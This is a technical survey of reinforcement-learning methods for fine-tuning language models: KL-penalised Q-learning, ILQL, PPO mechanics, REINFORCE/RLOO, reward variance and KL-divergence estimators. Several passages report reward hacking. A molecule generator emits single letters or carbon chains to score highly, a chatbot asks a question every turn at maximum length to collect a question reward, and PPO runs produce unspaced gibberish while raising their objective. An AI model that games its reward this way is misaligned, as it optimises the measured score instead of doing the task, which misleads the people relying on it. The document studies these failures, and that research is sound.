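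The second experiment used a text notation for molecules (creatine, for example, is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N). Of the starting model's strings, 30.3% represented valid molecules. The reward favoured validity, ease of synthesis and two measures of suitability as a drug. With Ψ-learning, the share of valid strings rose to 35.8% and the synthesis scores improved, but one of the drug measures fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the molecules had become simpler and contained more carbon.

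During development the model had also found ways to exploit the reward. It repeatedly produced the single letter N, or long chains of carbon, which score unrealistically high on the other drug measure. Jaques and colleagues added penalties by hand for strings that were too short or had too many carbons in a row. The KL penalty does little to prevent such outputs, because carbon was already very likely under the prior.

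### Why values are too high where data is missing

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the same penalty to chatbots. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They then trained new models on this fixed batch alone, so they could check a chatbot before any user talked to it.

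Ordinary Q-learning does badly in this setting because it takes a maximum over uncertain estimates. Suppose all 20,000 words in the chatbot's vocabulary have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4. Fox and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

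A model that can interact with users tends to correct the error, because it tries the overrated word, gets a poor response and lowers its estimate. A model trained on a fixed batch can't test its estimates this way, and the errors are largest for words that the batch rarely or never contains in that context. The update also spreads the error by copying the inflated value into the estimates for earlier words.

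The ln p term in the KL penalty lowers the value of words that have a low probability under the pretrained model, which are often the words that the batch doesn't cover. The penalty also replaces the maximum with the log of a sum weighted by the prior, which reduces the bias. In the example above, the average overestimate falls from about 4 to at most 0.5.

The second remedy used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Jaques and colleagues ran the slower copy of the network five times with different parts switched off and used the lowest of the five predictions. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the method lowers the estimate most where the predictions are most uncertain.

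### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

The reward combined seven signals with nearly equal weights. Some signals, such as positive sentiment, the number of words typed and laughter (measured by counting "ha"), depended on the user. Another gave the chatbot half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

Q-learning without the penalty exploited this last reward. The chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, writing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more plausible sentences and became noticeably polite and cheerful.

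Ninety online workers then talked to the chatbots and gave 718 ratings, scoring five qualities from 1 to 7. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 80 workers, 600 ratings and a batch of 45,179 pairs. The table gives the sum of the five scores, with margins of error of about 1 to 2 points. The batches and raters differed, so only scores within a column are comparable.

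| Training method | 2019 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | not given | 16.03 |
| Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Choosing the best of several words sampled from the prior | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The penalty clearly helped, while dropout alone made little difference. But in 2020, reinforcement learning made the chatbot worse than the model it started from, even with the penalty. The largest loss was in diversity, which fell from 4.05 to 2.65 with penalised Q-learning. Training did increase users' positive sentiment and laughter, which were among the rewards. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their rewards did not cover what makes a conversation good, at least with so little data. Models trained on a single reward did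 better, and the best, which avoided repetition, scored 15.48.

Both papers argue that reactions such as sentiment are a more practical source of feedback than explicit votes, because users seldom clicked the voting buttons. The evidence is mixed. In 2019, the model trained on user sentiment scored 15.40 and the one trained on votes 13.00, but in 2020 the scores were 14.40 and 14.53. Votes may have been scarce because users were asked to vote in the middle of a chat, in which case the shortage may not apply to explicit feedback in general.

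Also in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues kept the frozen prior and the KL penalty, but replaced the hand-made rewards with a reward model and replaced Q-learning with PPO. PPO was more practical for language models because it adjusts the pretrained model's probabilities directly. A Q-network's outputs are values, and a language model's raw outputs are a poor starting point for these because adding the same constant to all of them changes every value without changing the next-token probabilities.

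### Value-based methods after PPO

Some researchers continued to learn values from fixed datasets. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) objected that the earlier method had to query a language model throughout training, which added complexity and another source of error. To avoid taking a maximum over tokens that are missing from the data, their method, ILQL, trains a second output, V(s), on the values of the tokens that the data does contain. It penalises V more for being too low than too high. If half of those tokens have a value of 0 and half a value of 1, a 9-to-1 weighting puts V at 0.9, close to the maximum.

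ILQL generates text without training a new policy. It multiplies each token's probability under a supervised model by exp(k(Q − V)) and normalises, where k sets the strength of the adjustment. Users can change k without retraining. The result resembles the target distribution, with k in place of 1/β, but does not match it exactly because ILQL learns its values without a KL penalty.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which a model asks questions to identify an image. The model lost 1 point for each turn without success and 2 more for each yes-or-no answer. ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −7.48 for fine-tuning on only the better examples, −10.05 for their adaptation of Ψ-learning and −10.85 for plain supervised fine-tuning. When yes-or-no answers carried no penalty, the human data was already close to optimal and ILQL did no better than fine-tuning. ILQL also took about twice as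 long to train as supervised methods and needed two networks to generate text.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, returned to training on the model's own fresh responses. Their method, KLQ, solves the problem of the starting values by defining them through the policy:

Q(s, a) = β ln[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] + V(s)

This is the formula for the best policy, rearranged for a single token. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the language model's behaviour is unchanged. Training then fits Q to a blend of the reward a response earned and the network's own predictions partway through it. Any change in the relative values of tokens changes the policy, so KLQ needs no separate policy loss.

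Brown and colleagues prove that exact KLQ updates match those of a modified PPO that also penalises departures from the previous policy. This extra penalty is zero at the setting they used in their experiments, so the theorem does not fully explain how KLQ compares with standard PPO.

The experiments compared KLQ with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts and replies in dialogue, using models with about 1 billion parameters. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, using settings chosen for PPO. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, each judged with the responses in both orders, and the intervals were wide even at the 80% level. The evidence that Q-learning can match PPO at this scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better text.

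## Training against a reward model with PPO, step by step

PPO dates from 2017 and trains the policy on responses that the policy has just written. One iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts, often 512.
2. Sample a response to each prompt from the current policy, and store the log probability of every token.
3. Score each complete response with the reward model.
4. Run the reference policy over the same responses to get its log probability for every token.
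5. Turn the scores and log probabilities into a reward for each token.
6. Run the value function over each response to predict the reward still to come at every token, and use the predictions to estimate how much better or worse than expected each token turned out.
7. Update the policy to make the better tokens more likely, and update the value function to make its predictions more accurate.
8. Discard the responses and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

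### A reward for every token

The log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a program can charge the KL penalty token by token. Writing s_t for the prompt and the tokens before token t, the reward for token t is

R_t = −β ln[ π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ]

and the last token also receives the reward model's score, r(x, y).

For example, suppose a three-token response scores 1.2, with β = 0.1 and log ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9. The per-token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and −0.09 + 1.2 = 1.11. They sum to 1.08, which is the score minus 0.1 times the total log ratio. The second token's reward is positive because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference policy does.

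### The policy gradient and the advantage

The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all responses, where R is the score minus the KL penalty. Training needs its gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the expected reward fastest. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇J = average, over responses y drawn from π, of R(x, y) ∇ ln π(y | x)

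This is the policy gradient. A program can estimate it from samples by raising the log probability of each response in proportion to its reward. R depends on the policy through the KL penalty, but this adds nothing to the gradient on average, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇ ln π is zero. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline from R leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy.

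PPO goes further and estimates a separate advantage for each token. The advantage is the reward to expect once the policy has chosen the token, minus the reward to expect just before the choice. The value function V supplies the predictions, and generalised advantage estimation combines them with the actual rewards:

δ_t = R_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ_t is the surprise at token t, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. The discount factor γ was 1 in all three of OpenAI's main runs, so late rewards kept their full weight. Suppose the value function predicts 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 before the three tokens in the example. No reward comes after the last token, so the value there is 0.

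| Token | Reward | Predicted value before the token | Surprise δ (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the predicted reward, such as 1.08 − 0.6 = 0.48 for the first token. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because it depends on how one response turned out. At λ = 0, the advantage depends on the next prediction instead, which reduces the noise but lets errors in the value function affect the update. The choice of λ can reverse an update, as it does for the second token, which becomes less likely at λ = 0 and more likely at the other two settings.

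Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95. At that setting, the temporal-difference error at the last token of a 48-token summary has a weight of only 9% in the first token's advantage, so advantage estimates for early tokens still depend heavily on the value function.

### Two limits on how far the policy moves

Sampling responses is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to discourage large steps:

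ratio_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

objective for token t = min( ratio_t A_t, clip(ratio_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and ε has its usual value of 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability past 0.12 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering it past 0.08. When the probability has moved the wrong way, such as falling to 0.07 despite a positive advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can raise the probability again.

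The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but they measure from different starting points. The clip measures from the policy that generated the current batch, which changes with every iteration. A token whose probability rose by 20% in each of ten iterations would end up about six times as likely as before, without ever exceeding the clip's limit. The KL penalty always measures from the frozen reference policy, so after those ten iterations it would subtract 0.18 from the token's reward at β = 0.1, and it would subtract more if the probability kept rising. Removing the KL penalty changes which policy is best, while removing the clip does not, though it may make training less stable.

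### The value function

In the 2019 experiments, the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network so that its updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory.

A separate value network can also start from the weights of the reward model, which has already learned to judge the same kind of text. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the 2020 summarisation run, note that this can improve the first updates to the policy, but the value network's predictions are still inaccurate at first. In the summary discussed earlier, the reward model's output was −4.87 at the first token and the final score was 0.65, so a value network with the same weights would begin with an error of more than 5. Training reduces such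 errors by penalising the squared difference between each prediction and the reward that followed.

### Text that ends badly

Ziegler and colleagues wanted labellers to compare text that ended naturally, so they kept only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut them off there. For summaries, they required a line break between tokens 55 and 75. During reinforcement learning, they gave any response that broke the rule a fixed reward of −1 in place of its score.

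Huang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to every summary without an end-of-text token, because the reward model's score is meaningful only at that token. The rule also discourages summaries that exceed the length limit.

A fixed score for unfinished responses works as a penalty only if it is lower than the scores that responses usually get. In one example from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model gave −3.4 to a properly finished summary from a small supervised model. A policy that usually scored this low would gain by never finishing its responses, so the starting policy's scores are worth checking before copying the −1.

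### Scaling rewards and advantages

Besides normalising the reward model, Ziegler and colleagues divided the token rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. This scales the score and the KL penalty by the same factor, whereas rescaling the reward model changes only the score. Their code also shifts the advantages to a mean of 0 and scales them to a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the size of the updates steady as rewards change.

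Huang and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards led to shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 rated less favourably. Among summaries of similar length, the models with and without rescaling did about equally well. The summaries may have been shorter because the code subtracts the mean reward, rescales the result, and then adds the mean back. This adds a constant to every token's reward, which can favour shorter or longer text.

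### Mixing in pretraining text

The 2022 run, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, revealed a cost of this training. The models became worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary pretraining text to every update:

objective = average, over prompts x and responses y drawn from π, of { r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] } + c · average, over pretraining texts z, of ln π(z)

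The last term is the usual objective for predicting text, and c sets its weight. OpenAI used c = 27.8 and β = 0.02. It also used eight pretraining examples for every sampled response, which doubled the training time. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Reading-comprehension test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
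|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. When OpenAI raised β to 2, 100 times the default, and used the original pretrained model as the reference, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores still did not recover and its reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty covers only responses to the training prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behaviour on other text. The pretraining term acts on that other text directly. Even with this term, the model's scores on both tests slipped slightly below GPT-3's when OpenAI doubled the length of training.

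### Four networks in memory

PPO needs four networks at once: the policy, the reference policy for the KL penalty, the reward model for the scores, and the value function for the advantages.

The two networks that PPO trains take up most of the memory. In a common set-up, each weight in a trained network needs about 16 bytes for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen network needs only 2 bytes per weight. If all four networks have 6.9 billion parameters, the trained pair takes about 221 gigabytes and the frozen pair about 28 gigabytes. Supervised fine-tuning of one such network takes about 110 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues trained models of this size on eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and moved the two frozen networks into the computer's main memory.

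The networks can differ in size. In 2022, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value function with every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. This saved a lot of computation and avoided 175-billion-parameter reward models, which had been unstable to train and were therefore a poor starting point for a value function. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model produced equally strong policies.

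### Settings in OpenAI's three runs

The table gives the settings from Ziegler et al. (2019), Stiennon et al. (2020) and the InstructGPT run (2022). An episode is one sampled response, and B stands for billion parameters.

| Setting | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.77B | 1.3B and 6.7B | 1.3B, 6B and 175B |
| Batch size | 1,024 (style), 512 (summaries) | 512 (1.3B), 256 (6.7B) | 512 |
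| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1, in 8 parts |
| Policy updates, calculated from the rows above | 7,800 (style), 15,600 (summaries) | 7,800 (1.3B), 15,600 (6.7B) | 4,000 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (style), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | Chosen by search: 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B and 6B), 2.55 or 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ (175B) |

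The learning rate sets the size of each update. In the 2022 search, every run without pretraining text diverged at rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, so the higher rates used in 2019 and 2020 are not safe defaults. Runs with pretraining text were less sensitive to the rate. The 2022 run used each prompt about eight times, and OpenAI found no benefit from training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer.

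### Details that replications brought to light

Other groups could not reproduce these results from the published settings alone. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues released a reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 code, built to match the original learning curves. In a later study of the 2020 run, they listed more than 20 details that affect training. They used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for all three stages and repeated every run with four random seeds.

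Dropout, which many language models use in training, has to be off because it gives the same token a different log probability on each forward pass. This makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the PPO ratios away from 1 before any update. New code can be tested by checking that the KL divergence is zero at the first iteration and that every ratio is 1 at the first update from each batch.

Sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, so the sampled text no longer follows the model's original probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by building the temperature into the starting model. They divided its raw outputs by 0.7 or 0.5 once, then sampled and trained at a temperature of 1.

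Even a correct implementation can fail without any sign in the main training curve. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. These two runs scored higher than the others on the training objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. But their summaries included long strings of words with no spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. It therefore helps to read samples regularly and track the KL divergence separately from the reward.

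### The case for simpler estimators

Much of PPO's complexity exists to control noisy gradients and large, damaging updates. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these problems are rare when training starts from a good language model. Such a model gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less than those of a network with random weights. The paper also argues that there is little point in estimating values for unfinished responses, because the reward model scores only complete ones.

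"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) recommends REINFORCE, a method from 1992, which here treats the whole response as one action and applies the policy gradient directly. Its baseline can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses a better baseline. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. If four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the baseline for the first is 0.2 and its advantage is 0.8. The other advantages are 0, −0.27 and −0.53. Unlike an average over past prompts, the RLOO baseline removes any offset that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt. Neither version needs a value function, so three networks are enough.

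The best evidence for this view comes from removing parts of PPO one at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell as λ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Removing the clip did no harm. The clip had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which shows that the updates were already small. That result may not hold with higher learning rates or more passes over each batch.

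The direct comparisons between methods are less convincing. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against reference responses from the datasets.

| Method | Wins on Reddit summaries | Wins on dialogue (Llama) | Average length on dialogue (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 64.1% | 60.6 |

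PPO's dialogue responses were so short that its low score may reflect a badly tuned run rather than a weakness of the method. The gap of about 3 percentage points on summaries is a more plausible estimate of the difference between PPO and REINFORCE. RLOO did better still, but it also samples four responses for every prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation, and their responses were short, averaging at most about 100 tokens on dialogue. Their results are a good reason to try the simpler method first, especially when memory is scarce.

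### Reward variance and the speed of learning

All of these estimators depend on differences in reward between the responses the policy is likely to produce. If the reward model gives those responses nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from, even if the scores are in the right order.

The earlier example shows why. Its three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If each response has its own adjustable weight, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that weight is the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, 0.5. The gradients are therefore −0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. With rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the ranking is the same but every gradient is a tenth as large.

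Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. Raising the reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to this variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times lower, the lower bound on training time is ten times higher. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate weight for every response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a very high score to one good response.

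To test the idea, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used a publicly available reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and used them to label the preference data for five new reward models. These differed in what share of their training data came from the policy's own responses rather than an existing dataset. They made another reward model by compressing the true reward, which kept every ranking but brought the scores closer together. The table shows four of the reward models alongside the true reward.

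| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. But the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so accuracy mattered more as training went on.

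After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate models. Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with RLOO and GRPO, not PPO, but their theorem concerns the objective and assumes exact gradients, so it does not depend on which algorithm estimates them.

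Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increases in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

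## Measuring the KL penalty and choosing its strength

PPO code subtracts β times a log ratio from the reward at every sampled token. The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. Summing over the vocabulary gives the exact divergence at a single position, but requires holding both models' full next-token distributions in memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response involves 150 million probabilities per model. Most training code keeps only the sampled tokens' 1,000 probabilities per model and estimates the divergence from them.

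### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post by the lead author of PPO, compared three estimates. For a token y drawn from the policy, let w = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −ln w

k2 = (ln w)² / 2

k3 = w − 1 − ln w

The average of k1 is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values are often negative. k2 is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. This doesn't change the average, because w averages Σ π · π_ref/π = Σ π_ref = 1 over samples from the policy. k3 is also never negative, because k1 = −ln w and ln w never exceeds w − 1.

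Suppose the policy gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

k1 needs about 1,460 samples to bring its standard error down to a tenth of the true value, while k3 needs 12. In Schulman's own tests on pairs of normal distributions, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value at a divergence of 0.005, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a divergence of 0.5, the three were almost equally noisy and k2 was 25% too high.

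k3 has a weakness that these tests hardly touch. If the policy samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gives 0.1, then w is 100 and k3 is 94, while k1 is −4.6. One such token can dominate a batch. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* adds that k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy itself. Where memory allows, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by replacing each sampled log ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary.

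### Why a good estimate can have a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can still give a wrong gradient. The network's weights affect the average of an estimator k in two ways, by changing its value on a given sample and by changing which samples the policy draws. Applying the product rule to Σ π k gives

∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of k ∇ ln π

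If k is in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number and the policy gradient multiplies it by ∇ ln π, which gives only the average of k ∇ ln π. If k is in the loss, the code differentiates k but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so it gives only the average of ∇k.

Because the reference policy is frozen, ∇k1 = ∇ ln π, which averages to zero, as in the derivation of the policy gradient. The whole gradient therefore comes from the other term. This means k1 gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward, but adds only zero-mean noise when it is in the loss.

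In the two-token example, suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of A to σ(θ). When that probability is 0.5, ∇ ln π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient of the divergence is 0.275.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient if A is sampled | Gradient if B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
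| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.097 | −0.047 | 0.025 |

Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, it gives the correct gradient when used as a loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that using k3 as a loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). They call this a bug because it changes which policy is best. In the earlier example with three responses, the target at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, while the optimum under the reversed divergence is 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. At β = 0.1, the reversed divergence leaves about 3% each on A and B, while the true target leaves less than 0.02% on both together.

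With k3 in the reward, the gradient is that of the correct KL divergence minus that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Near the reference policy, these mostly cancel. Further away, the gradient can change sign. For example, if a policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference policy gives each 0.5, k3 is 0.14 for the common response and 2.39 for the rare one. The penalty then makes the rare response even rarer, and the average gradient is −0.20 when it should be 0.20.

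### What the choice does in training

Tang and Munos found that the error matters little while the policy stays close to the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL divergence as using the correct gradient. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, but using k3 in the loss made little progress.

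Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest comparison, in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using RLOO with five responses per problem and values of β from 0.05 to 1. Training was unstable in several runs with k1 in the loss. It collapsed partly or completely at every β with k3 in the reward, as expected from the sign change. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

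Of these two stable options, k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its scores with Qwen were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the model had not trained on. With Llama, they were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. Shah and colleagues conclude that configurations with the correct gradient should be the default, and that k3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, is usually stable but performs worse.

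Their most direct test of the cause was to use k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. In 150-step runs at β = 0.1, all the configurations with correct gradients outperformed k3 in the loss alone. But every comparison held β fixed, and the same β may not restrain the policy equally in both placements. Lower values of β gave better scores throughout, so k3 in the loss may have scored worse partly because it restrained the policy more. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one Tang and Munos made, would separate this effect from that of the incorrect gradient. Until someone runs it on these tasks, k1 in the reward is the safer default, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

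In the training library verl, `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` put the k1 estimator in the reward. In OpenRLHF, the same setup leaves `use_kl_loss` off and uses `k1` as the estimator.

### Corrections and a counterargument

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by π/π_old, the ratio that PPO already computes. On fresh samples the ratio equals 1, so the value of k3 does not change, but the derivative of the ratio supplies the missing term. The two terms add up to (1 − w)∇ ln π + (w − 1 − ln w)∇ ln π = −ln w ∇ ln π, which is what k1 gives in the reward for that token. In the example where w is 100, the size of the weight on the token's gradient falls from 99 to 4.6. DeepSeek says the oversized weights that k3 produces without the ratio make updates noisy, which degrades the samples over time and destabilises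 training.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists a similar correction and warns that k2's gradient also becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 because the exponential in k3 was unstable over long sequences.

These corrections still work one token at a time. They ignore a token's effect on the divergence of all later tokens, whereas a penalty in the reward includes it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue that ignoring this effect is better for long reasoning. They find that including it doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable.

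Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with the penalty in the reward, averaged 10.6% over seven sets of questions, and GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence about placement. A comparison that changed only the estimator is more informative. Zhang and Ba computed the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and sampled only the rest. This raised the score from 34.8% to 36.4% with the usual KL direction and to 42.3% with the reversed one. Adding a term that moves probability towards unlikely tokens raised the score with the usual direction to 42.5%. The reversed divergence that Tang and Munos call a bug can therefore help on a task, even though it does not optimise the stated objective.

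### Why published values of β are hard to compare

Ziegler and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and 0.03. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, Ouyang and colleagues 0.02, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic 0.001. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Of the first three groups, all at OpenAI, only Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale, setting the reward's variance to 1.

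If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the target distribution has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, that is 50 nats when s is 1 and 200 when s is 2. At β = 0.001 and s = 1, it is 500,000 nats. The normal approximation fails long before that, but a penalty this weak barely limits a run, since it subtracts only 0.1 from the score at a divergence of 100 nats.

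A small β has a different effect when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the starting model is correct with probability p, the target policy's KL divergence from it is at most −ln p, which is 2.3 nats at p = 0.1. *Euston* (2026) used this kind of reward with β = 0.001 to train a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true. Even at that value, the target stays near the starting model, but the penalty does little to stop the policy from drifting in ways that don't affect the reward.

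The effect of β also depends on where the penalty is applied. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.01. If the penalty is part of the reward, its contribution to the first token's gradient is multiplied by β times 10 nats. In a token-by-token loss, the multiplier is β times about 0.01. A baseline removes much of the larger number, but the same β can still have very different effects. GRPO also changes the balance between reward and penalty, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt. This triples the reward relative to the penalty if one response in eight is correct, and doubles it if half are correct.

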